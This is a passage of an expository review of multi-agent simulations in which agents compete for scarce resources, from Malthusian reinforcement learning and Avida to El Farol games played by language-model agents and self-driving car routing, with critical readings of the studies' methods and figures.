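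The carrying capacity K is fixed in the formula, but agents that share a regrowing resource can lower it by damaging the stock. *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* describes a version of Perolat's orchard that has room for thousands of agents and never resets. The agents receive no reward. Each has an energy level that depends on what it eats. An agent reproduces if its energy stays high enough for long enough, and dies if its energy falls too low. Children inherit their parent's neural network with small mutations.

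In the run analysed most closely, food and population both grew until there were so many agents that they almost wiped out the food. Some agents then travelled in straight lines and ate whatever they passed, while others stayed by a patch, ate only occasionally and let the food spread. Later, 50 of the evolved agents were each placed alone in small test worlds with different amounts of food. Nine of them ate more readily when food was scarce than when it was plentiful, which makes sense because dense patches regrow faster and are worth saving.

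When the researchers let the agents in the plentiful test world reproduce, the newcomers caused consumption per agent to rise. It later fell as the group spread out and stayed near food without eating it. The newcomers were the tested agents' own offspring, so this restraint may depend on relatedness, as signalling did among the robots. Survivorship is a bigger concern because three of the five runs ended in collapse, so restraint developed only in populations that survived the scarcity they had caused.

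### Islands that grow and shrink

Two years after Gathering, Leibo, Perolat and colleagues (2019), in *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning*, turned population growth into a training method. They named it after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that populations grow when incomes rise. Their agents belong to species, and all members of a species share one neural network. The members are spread over many islands, which are separate copies of the same game. After each round, the algorithm calculates the species' average return φᵢ on each island i and uses it to adjust a weight wᵢ. The share of the species that goes to island i in the next round is:

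μᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ)

Apart from a term that keeps some members on the poorer islands, the adjustment works out as:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α μᵢ (φᵢ − φ̄)

Here φ̄ is the species' average return over all islands and α sets the speed of change. Suppose 960 members are split evenly between two islands and earn returns of 6 on one and 2 on the other, so φ̄ is 4. If α is 0.1, the weights move to 0.1 and −0.1, and the better island gets about 528 members next time, up from 480. If the extra members get in each other's way, returns there fall and the inflow slows.

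Leibo and colleagues kept the total number of agents constant so that the amount of computation would stay fixed. One island's population can grow only if others shrink, so the "population growth" is migration. The method can crowd an island, but it can't make the population collapse on all islands at once.

"Malthusian Reinforcement Learning" tests its method on a game called Clamity, in which agents start as larvae in the middle of a map and can swim or settle. An agent that settles turns into a clam, never moves again, and earns reward by filtering food through its growing shell. Rich patches of nutrients lie more than ten steps from the start, where new larvae can't see them.

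An agent learning alone has trouble finding the patches. Suppose a settled clam earns 1 per step in open water and 2 beside a patch, and a game lasts 250 steps. Settling on step 1 earns 249, settling in open water on step 6 earns 244, and settling beside a patch on step 15 earns 470. An agent that tries swimming a little further each time sees its reward fall at first, so it learns to settle at once. When there are many agents, crowding changes this because clams can't filter food while their shells touch. An agent surrounded by others does better to swim away, and as the agents spread out, some of them reach the patches.

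The researchers tested each trained network with one agent playing alone. Agents from the Malthusian training consistently swam to a patch. Agents trained only in 32 parallel solitary games never learned to do so, and agents with an added reward for curiosity found the patches only occasionally. The most successful islands had stabilized at about 32 agents, so the researchers also tried islands with a fixed population of 32, a standard form of self-play (training against copies of oneself). These agents also discovered the patches, but less reliably, and eventually went back to settling immediately. Crowding alone was therefore enough for agents to discover the patches, and the changing population seems to have helped them keep swimming to them.

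Since the tested agents had no rivals, their long swim came from their training. But it was also the best strategy for a lone agent, and a small part of their training had been solitary. The result is therefore little evidence of whether agents would keep a competitive habit that no longer benefited them.

### Four species instead of one

In a second game, Allelopathy, agents eat two types of shrub that slow each other's growth. The reward rises each time an agent eats the same type again and drops to 1 when it switches. If the reward rises by one each time, an agent earns 55 points for eating ten shrubs of one type, but only 10 for eating ten shrubs of alternating types. An agent that specializes in one type also helps agents that specialize in the other, because it clears away the shrubs that slow the growth of theirs.

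Leibo's group compared one species of 960 agents with four species of 240, in both cases spread over 60 islands. Island populations grew more slowly with four species but ended up the same size. The four species earned more reward, both in total and per agent, probably because each species could become good at one job, whereas a single shared network had to learn both jobs and how to choose between them.

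The four species also did better in a version where one type of shrub was more common but worth at most 8 points, compared with 250 for the other. Population pressure led to a division of labour in which both kinds of specialist benefited from the other's presence, although the agents eating the common shrub would have been better off in the other role.

### Niches in Avida

A niche is a way of getting resources, such as eating a particular food. When many agents use one niche, a newcomer can gain by using another. This happened in Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. In *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms* (Chow, Wilke and colleagues, 2004), there were nine resources, and a program had to perform a particular logic function to use each one. Using a resource gave a program energy to copy itself faster but left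 less for the others. Every run began with a simple ancestor that could perform none of the functions.

The population stayed at 3,000 while the researchers varied the supply of all nine resources over six orders of magnitude. The number of species that evolved peaked at intermediate supply, and no run ended with more than six. In one typical run with six species, each species used more of at least one resource than any other species did.

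An invented example shows why the middle is best. A hundred programs use resource A until one mutates and switches to resource B. Each program can use at most 2 units, and performing the function for B subtracts 0.2 from its gain.

| Supply of each resource | What each user of A gets | What the mutant gets, after its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | −0.1 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.8 |

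At the lowest supply, the mutant would lose more than it gained by using B, even if it had all of B to itself. At the highest, A is so plentiful that the mutant has no shortage to avoid. The mutant gains only at supplies in between, and its advantage shrinks as its type becomes more common, so both types persist.

When resources became superabundant, programs no longer competed for them but still competed for places, because there was room for only 3,000 programs. Each new program replaced a randomly chosen one, so the species that copied itself fastest took over.

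In another evolutionary model, from *Trade-offs drive resource specialization and the gradual establishment of ecotypes*, abundance also reduced diversity, but extreme scarcity did not, and the number of types kept rising as supply fell. In the invented example, the loss of diversity at the lowest supply comes entirely from the fixed cost of using B, so the models' results may differ because they treat such costs differently.

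Niches can also be kinds of problem. In *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations*, Li (2026) had learners compete to predict things such as weather, traffic and prices under changing conditions, with only the best learner in each round updating its beliefs. Learners that started out identical came to specialise in different conditions, and varied populations did 26.5% better than uniform ones. The abstract credits "competition alone", but the rule that only winners learn accounts for much of the effect. If conditions never change, all the learners specialise in the same thing.

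### Bigger crowds in Neural MMO

*Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du et al., 2019) studied crowding in a survival game modelled on online role-playing games. Agents look for food and water on a large map and earn a reward of 1 for each step they stay alive. The food supply sets the map's carrying capacity. An agent uses one unit of food per step. A forest tile provides five units and then takes 40 steps on average to regrow, so each agent needs about eight tiles, even if every tile is eaten as soon as it regrows. A map with 800 forest tiles could feed at most about 100 agents.

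The researchers trained agents in worlds with up to 16, 32, 64 or 128 agents, then put agents from different worlds together. Those from larger populations consistently survived longer. On a single fixed map, larger populations also explored more of the terrain. When the researchers divided the agents into more species with separate networks, the species spread into different regions, but only where the map was big and rich enough.

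The agents from larger populations may have won because they had seen more kinds of situation, rather than because competition made them more capable. Two other things changed along with population size. The worlds with up to 16 agents had one species and those with up to 128 had eight, so agents in the larger worlds also met more varied rivals. Each world's limit was also a random number up to the maximum, so agents in the largest setting practised at every density from nearly empty to very crowded, while those in the smallest never met more than 15 others.

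Suarez and colleagues call competition a "curriculum magnifier" because it can increase the challenges an environment already offers but can't create new ones. It can increase fighting as well as exploration. In the full game, agents can attack each other, and the attacker takes one unit of food and one of water from its target for each point of damage. A close-range attack kills in one hit, and agents learned to keep their distance. When agents could benefit from fighting, the division into regions was less clear.

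### Working harder for the same total

Agents under pressure may find no new niche and just put more effort into the old one. In China people call this involution, meaning competition that intensifies while the rewards stay the same. *Involution Game with Migration and Spatial Heterogeneity of Social Resources* (Li, Ge and Shi, 2026) models it on a grid of 10,000 cells, each with a fixed amount of resource. An agent competes for its own cell and the four next to it. It chooses low effort, which subtracts 0.1 from its reward in each competition, or high effort, which subtracts 0.2. The competitors divide each cell's resource in proportion to their effort.

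When two agents compete for a cell worth 1.5, their payoffs are:

| | Other agent: low effort | Other agent: high effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent: low effort** | 0.65, 0.65 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| **Agent: high effort** | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.55, 0.55 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent with a rival does better with high effort whatever the rival chooses, but if both choose it, they divide the same 1.5 and each ends up 0.1 worse off than if both had chosen low effort. An agent with no rival gets the whole cell either way, so it does best with low effort.

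The simulated agents tend to copy the effort level of agents that are doing better, and to move next to them, rather than learn from rewards as Leibo's do. With equal resources everywhere, the share of agents choosing high effort rose from about 0.75 with 2,000 agents to 0.99 with 3,000, and to 1 in larger populations. This may be because agents in larger populations face rivals more often, so they gain more by switching to high effort. If agents are scattered at random and their rivals make low effort, the share of an agent's competitions that have no rival falls from about 41% with 2,000 agents to 24% with 3,000, and the average gain from switching rises from about 0.05 to 0.09.

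In Li and colleagues' model, agents work harder because they have more rivals to take from and more to win, not because each has less. Adding agents does reduce the supply per agent, but when Li and colleagues reduced it by cutting the total resource instead, effort fell. Giving the agents more resources makes the waste worse.

Migration didn't help either, at least in the runs with a moderate supply. Nearly all agents chose high effort when they could migrate, compared with none when they couldn't, even though the paper elsewhere describes migration as suppressing involution. The movement rule probably explains this. Agents go where others are already successful, so they gather in the richer half of the map, whereas Leibo's clams escaped by swimming away from the crowd. The model is meant to describe people such as food delivery riders, so its exact numbers aren't a forecast for AI agents.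 But the payoffs would be the same for any agents that can win a larger share of a fixed total by putting in more effort.

### Moving, straining or fighting

Whether pressure leads to new niches, wasted effort or conflict depends on what else an agent can do with its time. Suppose twelve agents share a patch that yields 24 apples a day, and a second patch nearby yields six. An agent that moves to the unused patch gets six apples instead of two. Robbing a neighbour, if that were possible, would leave it with only four, so it does better to move. Once two or three agents have moved, everybody gets about 2.5 apples. There is then little to gain by following them, but robbing a neighbour would double an agent's harvest. If robbery is impossible but faster pickers get a bigger share, the agents will waste effort picking faster.

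Agents must also be able to reach the unused patch. In Clamity, they could swim to the nutrients, and in Avida, a few mutations could give them access to a new resource. If a wall or an armed neighbour had closed off the second patch, as in Perolat's orchard, it would not have helped them.

New niches may also fill up. In Avida, a fixed limit of 3,000 programs kept the population from growing to match what it had discovered. If agents that eat well keep reproducing, the second patch will eventually be as crowded as the first, and agents will again have to choose between straining, fighting and holding back. A new niche therefore only postpones crowding, unless agents keep finding more.

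Relatedness might affect whom agents fight and whom they help. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes an environment in which agents reproduce and earn reward according to the genes they share with others. It predicts that agents will help even distant relatives while resources are plentiful, but only closer ones as the population nears its carrying capacity. This is only a prediction, though it follows from Hamilton's reasoning, since an apple given to a distant relative is one that a closer relative can't have.

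### Does competition produce capability?

One possible benefit of population pressure is that it keeps agents learning. Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024), in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, point out that an agent in a small, unchanging world soon settles into repeating the same actions, generates no new experience and stops improving. A growing population changes the world around it. As more agents adopt a strategy that works, it becomes less effective, so they have to find others, even though each is only pursuing its own reward.

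Clamity is the best evidence for this among these experiments, because the agents used what they had learned in a crowd to do better alone. It doesn't show that competition was necessary. The crowd helped by making the middle of the map a bad place to settle, and a designer could do the same by forbidding agents to settle there. But the designer would have to know in advance where the poor solution was, which isn't necessary with a crowd. The Neural MMO tournaments are weaker evidence, since they measured how well agents survived among rivals, and some of what helps with that is useless elsewhere.

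Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues also argue that population pressure often fails to lead agents to solutions that require cooperation, because it works through competition. They add that arms races, in which each side improves in response to the other, tend to stall in two-player zero-sum games because skilled players cycle through a small set of strategies.

On a more pessimistic reading, competition makes agents better at whatever the environment rewards, which may be fighting. When Suarez's group held tournaments with combat switched on, every population that had trained with combat easily beat those that had only learned to forage. The researchers included this comparison only to check that training worked. A crowded environment that rewards attacks can therefore produce agents that are better at attacking, and a designer can't tell from a higher survival score whether they achieved it by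 exploring or by killing their neighbours.

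## Congestion: too many agents for one service

Congestion can occur even when there is enough of a resource for everyone. Suppose seven electric cars share two chargers, and each car needs an hour's charge a day. The chargers are available for a total of 48 hours a day and the cars need only seven, but if three cars arrive at six o'clock, one has to wait. Drivers could spread out if they knew each other's plans, but agents that decide at the same moment without communicating have to guess what the others will do.

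### A bar with room for sixty

The economist W. Brian Arthur turned this guessing problem into a game named after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe that had Irish music on Thursdays. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (Arthur, 1994), 100 people decide independently each week whether to go. They enjoy the evening only if fewer than 60 turn up, and all they know is how many came in past weeks.

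Going to the bar is the better choice only if most people stay at home. A forecast that everybody shares will be wrong. If all 100 people expect a quiet evening, all 100 go and the bar is packed.

In Arthur's simulations, each person had a handful of simple forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks", and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance swung from week to week, but the average always settled at 60. When attendance ran low for a while, rules that forecast low numbers became more accurate, so more people followed them and went. Zambrano (2004) later showed mathematically that attendance in this model comes to resemble the game's mixed-strategy equilibria, in which each person goes with a fixed probability. The bar can still be packed one week and half empty the next, even with an average attendance of 60.

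A few years later, the physicists Challet and Zhang reduced the game to its simplest form, the minority game, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win a round, and if fewer win, places go unused. Each player remembers which side won the last few rounds and has several strategies for choosing a side based on that record.

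Players with longer memories wasted fewer places. But giving each player more strategies to choose from made the average player do worse, and a population of copies of the best player was extremely wasteful. So it was clear long before anyone tried the game on language models that some kinds of sophistication help a group and others hurt it.

### The coin-flip baseline

Agents can also decide whether to try a service without using forecasts. If the service can handle C agents at once and there are N of them, each can try with probability C/N, so that on average C agents try. In *Crowd effects and volatility in a competitive market* (1998), Johnson, Hart and Hui used this rule as a reference point for the bar game.

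With seven cars and two chargers, each car tries with probability 2/7. The chance that exactly k cars try is:

P(k) = [7! / (k!(7 − k)!)] × (2/7)^k × (5/7)^(7−k)

No car tries in 9.5% of rounds, one does in 26.6%, and two do in 31.9%. In the remaining 32.1%, three or more try and overload the service. So the agents overload it about a third of the time even though their average demand exactly matches its capacity. A rota that gave each car two turns in every seven rounds would prevent overloads, but somebody would have to assign the turns.

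Coin flips are independent of each other, whereas agents that reason alike tend to try at the same time. If each of N agents tries with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' choices, the variance of total demand is:

Var(demand) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For the seven cars, the variance is 1.4 when ρ is 0, 3.1 when ρ is 0.2, and 10 when ρ is 1. When ρ is 1, the cars always act together, so all seven try in two rounds out of seven and none try in the rest.

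Higher variance can make overloads larger without making them more frequent. The perfectly synchronised cars overload the chargers in 29% of rounds, slightly less often than independent cars do. But every overload involves seven cars, and the chargers are idle in all other rounds. Such overloads could be much worse on a power grid, where a larger excess does more damage.

When groups of players make opposite choices, attendance can vary less than if everyone chose at random. In a minority game with 101 players, the variance of attendance on one side is N/4, or about 25, if everyone flips a fair coin, and N²/4, or about 2,550, if they all move together. If half the players always do the opposite of the other half, the swings nearly cancel. Johnson and colleagues call the two halves a crowd and an anticrowd. Their theory also explains why memory mattered, since players with very short memories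 have few distinct strategies available and many end up using the same one.

### Five levels of sophistication

Neil Johnson, one of the physicists behind the crowd theory, has since tried a similar game with language models. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents competed for a service with a capacity of one to six. The agents used small, old models from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families, with 124 to 410 million parameters, which could run on a device without an internet connection.

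Each round, a model receives a list of recent demand, such as "3,1,2,4,", and assigns a probability to each possible next number. A separate program adds up the probabilities of the numbers that fit within capacity. The sum, q, is the model's forecast of the chance that there will be room. The agent itself never learns what the capacity is. What it does with the forecast depends on its disposition, d, a number between 0 and 1:

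chance of trying = dq + (1 − d)(1 − q)

An agent with d = 1 follows its forecast, so if the forecast q is 0.1, it tries to use the service 10% of the time. An agent with d = 0 does the opposite and tries 90% of the time. An agent with d = 0.5 tries half the time regardless of the forecast.

An agent that tries scores +1 if demand is within capacity and −1 if the service is overloaded. An agent that holds back scores +1 if the service is overloaded and −1 if it isn't. Johnson compared five kinds of population:

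| Level | How the agents decide |
|---|---|
| 1 | Each tries with probability C/N |
| 2 | Identical models, with dispositions that adapt |
| 3 | Different models, whose forecasts the agents always follow |
| 4 | Different models, with dispositions that adapt |
| 5 | As level 4, but agents also sense each other and form groups |

Johnson worked out the first two levels mathematically and simulated the others, running 500 rounds from each of 20 random seeds at every capacity. When capacity was below half the number of agents, level 1 had the fewest overloads and level 2 the most, and levels 4 and 5 also overloaded heavily. With a capacity of four or more, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overloads fell almost to zero as capacity rose. All five curves cross near C/N = 0.5, and he concludes that sophistication typically hurts below this ratio and helps above it.

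Forming groups reduced overload when capacity was scarce and slightly increased it when capacity was plentiful. The agents usually split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent on its own. Johnson's explanation is that a group whose members all act the same way adds to the variance in proportion to the square of its size. Groups of three, three and one give 3² + 3² + 1² = 19, compared with 7² = 49 for a single group of seven.

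### What a fair coin can explain

Level 1 is an odd starting point for a scale of sophistication. One table describes its agents as identical language models, but according to the methods section they flip weighted coins without using a model. The coins are weighted by C/N, so the designer has built in the ratio that is supposed to decide the outcome.

The agents at levels 4 and 5 have no such adjustment. Their starting dispositions are evenly spaced from 0 to 1 and add up to 3.5. If all seven models made the same forecast, the average number of agents trying would be 3.5q + 3.5(1 − q) = 3.5, regardless of the forecast or the capacity. Consistent with this, Johnson reports that demand at level 5 stays around three or four even when there is room for more.

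Seven agents that each flip a fair coin also produce an average demand of 3.5. A short calculation shows how often they would overload the service, compared with agents whose coins are weighted to match capacity:

| Capacity | Overload with coins weighted C/N | Overload with fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 94% |
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |
| 6 | 34% | 1% |

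The fair coins do badly when capacity is scarce and well when it is plentiful. The two columns cross at C/N = 0.5, where a coin weighted C/N is a fair coin. At a capacity of one, the fair coins overload the service in 94% of rounds, and the agents at level 5 overloaded it in 91.5%. Coins produce the crossover without any intelligence, so it is not evidence that intelligence makes things worse or better. Johnson found that the crossover still appears when the starting dispositions are random, but dispositions drawn evenly between 0 and 1 would also average about a half.

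Coins can't explain every difference between the levels, such as why level 2 does worst or why groups help under scarcity. But these differences also provide little evidence about intelligence, because no level replaces a weaker model with a stronger one. "Learning" here means adjusting one number, the disposition, while the language model stays the same, and at level 4 each adjustment is a small random change. The groups come from a program that tracks each agent's loyalty and, when it runs low, moves the agent to a group with a similar disposition. The abstract describes the groups as forming spontaneously, although Johnson acknowledges that it is an open question whether agents would form them without the program.

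The size of the benefit from groups is also unclear. Johnson writes that groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points with seven agents and a capacity of two, but a figure caption gives the same reduction for fifteen agents and a capacity of six (a ratio of 0.40). The t-statistic of 13.6 given in the text for fifteen agents roughly matches a change of 11.9 points with the caption's standard error of 0.9. The two settings could have produced the same number by coincidence, but a mix-up seems more likely, in which case the effect for seven agents could be larger or smaller than 11.9 points.

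Johnson advises a city with seven cars and two chargers to use identical cheap software, and one with five chargers to invest in diverse models and reinforcement learning. With five chargers, overloads would already occur only 6% of the time if each car decided by flipping a fair coin. An average of about one and a half chargers would then be empty, and a group whose demand stays at three or four leaves a similar number unused. A low overload rate can therefore be a sign of waste. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) document this kind of underuse in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*.

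The ratio is useful to know, and Johnson is right that a designer can often calculate it in advance, at least if the number of agents stays fixed.

### Winning by staying away

When the service had a capacity of one, followers at level 5 won 84.2% of the time, while the service was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds. Johnson interprets this as some individuals benefiting from collective failure.

But an agent can win without getting the resource. An agent that tries to use the service can win only in the 8.5% of rounds with no overload, so at least 75.7 percentage points of the followers' 84.2% win rate must come from holding back while others overloaded the service. For example, a driver who correctly predicted that the charger would be busy and stayed home would count as a winner, even with an empty battery.

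When the capacity is one, the scoring even favours overload. If exactly one of seven agents tries to use the service, only that agent wins, but if two try and overload it, the five that held back win. Seven agents choosing independently at random would maximise the expected number of winners if each tried about 40% of the time, which would overload the service in about 84% of rounds. An agent trained on this score has little reason to prevent overloads, so a high overload rate doesn't show that it has failed at its task.

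### Larger models in the same game

In a companion study, *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) ran 43 experiments on commercial models, with three or four agents and a capacity of one or two. Unlike the small models, these agents knew both the capacity and the number of players. They saw the attendance in the last five to ten rounds and then chose whether to go, without communicating.

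With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the service in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. If each agent had decided by coin flip, the service would have been overloaded in 31.25% of rounds. Comparing the larger models with the smaller ones is the more direct test of whether greater capability makes the outcome worse.

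Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning synchronises the agents' choices, but this can't fully explain the larger models' results. An overload requires at least three of the four agents to request the service, so if average demand equalled the capacity of two, overloads could occur in at most two thirds of rounds. The larger models overloaded the service in 72.5% of rounds, so their average demand must also have exceeded its capacity.

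One reason may be the prompts. Most agents received a sentence or two of personality, and in groups of three larger models with a capacity of one, this made an enormous difference:

| Personality of all three agents | Rounds with overload |
|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% |
| Contrarian | 70% |
| Trend-following | 81% |
| Optimistic | 89% |

If each agent chose at random with probability C/N, the result would be 25.9%. The gap between cautious and optimistic agents is 64 points, more than three times the gap between larger and smaller models. Mori and Johnson caution that the mix of personalities and the method of adding randomness to choices may have differed between the two model sizes. Without a comparison that holds everything else equal, the gap between model sizes is weak evidence that larger models coordinate worse.

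Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Overloading a service with a capacity of two takes at least three agents, so if four agents overload it in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must take part in an overload in at least 54% of rounds. Yet 19 of the 20 agents in the larger models' four-player runs belong to a category whose members took part in only 21% of rounds on average. Either the figures come from different runs or one of them is wrong.

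That category is one of the study's three "tribes". After the games, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort 154 agents into these tribes by how often they went, how often they succeeded and similar measures. The agents didn't form the tribes or know about them, and two agents could belong to the same tribe without ever having played each other.

Agents do better in a version of the game where they can talk and change their decisions. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed 20 copies of GPT-4o on a grid around a bar that became uncomfortable once 12 were inside. The prompt gave them no goal. In all ten runs, the number in the bar settled slightly above the limit. One agent left when the bar was crowded and told the others that it was making room for them.

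Talking may have helped the agents, but the rules may have helped too. The agents moved one square at a time, and those inside the bar knew immediately whether it was too full. They stayed 76.5% of the time when it was comfortable and 42.4% of the time when it was crowded. Agents in the other experiments had to commit all at once and found out about crowding only afterwards.

### Overload without ill will

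Agents in these games can't attack each other or shut each other out. Scores depend on how many agents try to use the service, so an agent gains nothing from harming a particular rival. Agents can overload the service simply by making the same reasonable guess.

Learning can fail even when no agent would want to leave the outcome that is best for the group. In *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions*, Psarou, Akman and colleagues (2025) simulated 22 drivers choosing between two routes. Traffic was fastest when everyone took the shorter route, and no driver could then gain by switching. Human drivers in this arrangement took 53.1 seconds on average.

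When one self-driving car replaced one of the humans, it quickly learned to take the shorter route. When ten cars learned at once, five of the seven algorithms tested failed to find the best solution, and the other two needed the equivalent of thousands of days of commuting to find it. With independent Q-learning, one of the failing methods, the self-driving cars averaged 68.7 seconds and the remaining humans 67.9. The cars kept changing one another's environment as they learned. This problem involves no more hostility than El Farol, but it differs because in El Farol everyone does badly if they all make the same choice.

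In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a follow-up on a similar network, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) changed the reward to penalize each self-driving car for the delay it caused others. They measured this delay by rerunning each day's traffic without that car. With deep Q-learning, the average travel time fell from 64.1 to 56.8 seconds for the self-driving cars and from 70.3 to 50.9 for the humans. Taking account of each other apparently helped the self-driving cars themselves by making their learning more stable.

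Selfish routing also slows other drivers on real road networks, though the effect is small. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated traffic in the German city of Ingolstadt. When self-driving cars made up 40% of traffic and minimised only their own travel times, everyone else's journeys took 1.7% longer. When the self-driving cars were also set to reduce the delay they caused others, this increase fell to 1.1% and their own journeys became faster. Giving that delay too much weight, however, slowed the self-driving cars and traffic as a whole.

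A designer could distinguish poor coordination from competitive behaviour by giving the seven cars the rota, with enough turns for each to charge fully. If the cars had only been guessing badly, they would benefit from following it, and the overloads should stop. If a fully charged car kept taking other cars' turns, bad guessing would no longer explain its behaviour.

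## When scarcity favours cooperation

In Gathering, agents trained with few apples attacked each other more, but scarcity doesn't always increase conflict. In some simulated populations, peaceful agents survive only when resources are scarce. In others, scarcity favours agents that hunt together or leave food for others. The results differ partly because agents in Gathering can fire as often as they like, however few apples they have picked, whereas an animal or a robot needs energy to fight.

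### Attackers that run out of resources

Requejo and Camacho (2013), in *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents*, built a mathematical model in which every agent holds either one unit of a resource or none. An attacker that holds a unit picks other agents at random and steals whatever they hold, but it loses its own unit with probability q each time it attacks. An attacker without a unit can't attack.

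The remaining agents never attack. They don't steal, but they don't share or help either, so "passive" describes them better than "cooperators", the term Requejo and Camacho use. Both types receive new units from the environment at the same average rate. An agent that holds one unit and gets another splits into two copies with one unit each. Agents die at random, just often enough to keep the population size constant.

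The outcome depends on q and on a ratio, β, which is the attack rate divided by the inflow of resources per agent. If an attacker with a unit makes ten attacks in the time an average agent takes to receive one unit, β is 10. A shortage raises β, and so does faster attacking. Passive agents die out when β is below a critical value and survive alongside attackers when it is above. The critical value is approximately:

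β ≈ 1/q³

For q = 0.5 the approximation gives 8, and the exact equations give 7.58. If agents lose less by attacking, with q = 0.25, β has to reach about 64 before passive agents can survive.

Solving the model's equations for q = 0.5 gives these shares of the population once it has settled down:

| β | Passive agents | Attackers that hold a unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 54% |
| 5 | 0% | 32% |
| 10 | 13% | 18% |
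| 20 | 33% | 9% |
| 40 | 43% | 4% |

Requejo and Camacho attribute this to scarcity leaving few attackers able to attack. When units arrive slowly, most attackers are waiting for one at any given moment, partly because they also rob each other. (In *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a simulation with language-model agents, selfish agents likewise sometimes attacked one another first when resources were scarce.) In a population of only attackers, the share holding a unit is roughly 1/(βq). At the critical β, this share equals q², or about a quarter when q is 0.5. Below that share, too few attackers hold a unit to wipe out the passive agents.

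Scarcity also makes each attack less worthwhile, because most targets have nothing to steal. In an all-attacker population with β at 7.58, 24% of agents hold a unit, so 24 out of 100 attacks hit a target that has one. In 12 of these, the attacker also keeps its own unit and reproduces. In the other 12, it loses its own unit and the stolen one only replaces it. The remaining 76 attacks gain nothing, and in 38 of them the attacker loses its unit. With β at 2, 27 out of 100 attacks lead to a birth and only 23 leave the attacker without a unit.

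Passive agents never make up the whole population, because if nearly everyone were passive, most agents would hold a unit and an attacker would do very well. With q = 0.5, the passive share stays below about 53% however scarce resources become.

Agents in this model meet at random and remember nothing, so helpful neighbours and good reputations can't explain why the passive ones survive. But the result requires something other than the resource, such as space, to limit the population. In Requejo and Camacho's earlier models, the resource itself limited the population. Passive agents can survive in such models too, as *Analytical models for well-mixed populations of cooperators and defectors under limiting resources* (2012) describes. But cutting the supply shrank the population in proportion and left the mix of types unchanged, because each survivor received as much as before.

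### Getting something or getting a lot

Resources can also be scarce in the sense that agents rarely get a chance to obtain any. *Pay-off scarcity causes evolution of risk-aversion and extreme altruism* (Evans, 2018) studied this case with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to divide a resource, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. The simulated agents lived on a grid and played with their neighbours. Each had a fixed offer and a fixed minimum it would accept, both inherited from its parent with small mutations.

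Whenever an agent reproduced, its offspring replaced one of the four agents next to it. Half the time it replaced the poorest of the four, and otherwise one chosen at random. In one set of simulations, a game took place at each grid square only about once in 80 lifetimes, so most agents died without playing. The average offer in these simulations settled at 70% of the resource, and came close to 75% for some settings.

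Such generous offers can survive because, when almost every agent has nothing, an agent with anything is the richest in its neighbourhood. Suppose one of the four agents facing replacement has won something and the other three have nothing. The winner is safe if the poorest agent is replaced, and has a 1/4 risk if the choice is random. The two are equally likely, so its overall risk is 1/8, compared with 1/4 if it had also won nothing. Its risk is the same whether it won 0.3 or 0.9 of the resource.

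Suppose one proposer demands 90% and gets it half the time, for an average of 0.45, while another offers 70%, is always accepted, and keeps 0.3. The greedy agent earns more on average, but its risk of replacement is 3/16, compared with 1/8 for the generous one. Evans proves more generally that when payoffs are rare enough, a strategy's survival depends mainly on its chance of getting something and hardly on its average income.

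The proof assumes that only relative wealth matters. If an agent needed half the resource to survive a winter, keeping 30% of it would be no better than keeping none.

Rare payoffs also did less to reward generosity than the average offer suggests. Neighbours tended to be relatives with similar strategies, so selection removed agents that would refuse an offer like their own. Among the rest, the size of an agent's offer mattered little, because its neighbours would accept it. Mutations then spread the population fairly evenly over every combination in which an agent's offer is at least as high as the minimum it would accept. The average offer across those combinations is two thirds. The simulations therefore mostly show that generosity stops being a handicap. With other death and mutation rates, selfish offers could still dominate. The agents also had no way to rob each other, so the model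 can't show whether rare payoffs would discourage theft.

### When hunting alone is no longer enough

A shortage can also make a partner more valuable. *Dying to cooperate* (Ibbotson, Jimenez-Romero and Page, 2021) simulated a Stag Hunt with 100 agents that hunted only hares and 100 that hunted only stags. Hare hunters work alone. Two stag hunters who meet search together, and each gets the full reward if they find a stag. But a stag hunter who meets a hare hunter follows it uselessly until the hare hunter catches a hare or one of them dies. In harsher environments, each agent lost more energy per time step, from 0.02 up to 0.12.

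Hare hunters did better up to a loss of 0.06. As conditions worsened beyond that, stag hunters became more likely to survive, especially if stags were worth much more than hares. At a loss of 0.1, only stag hunters survived.

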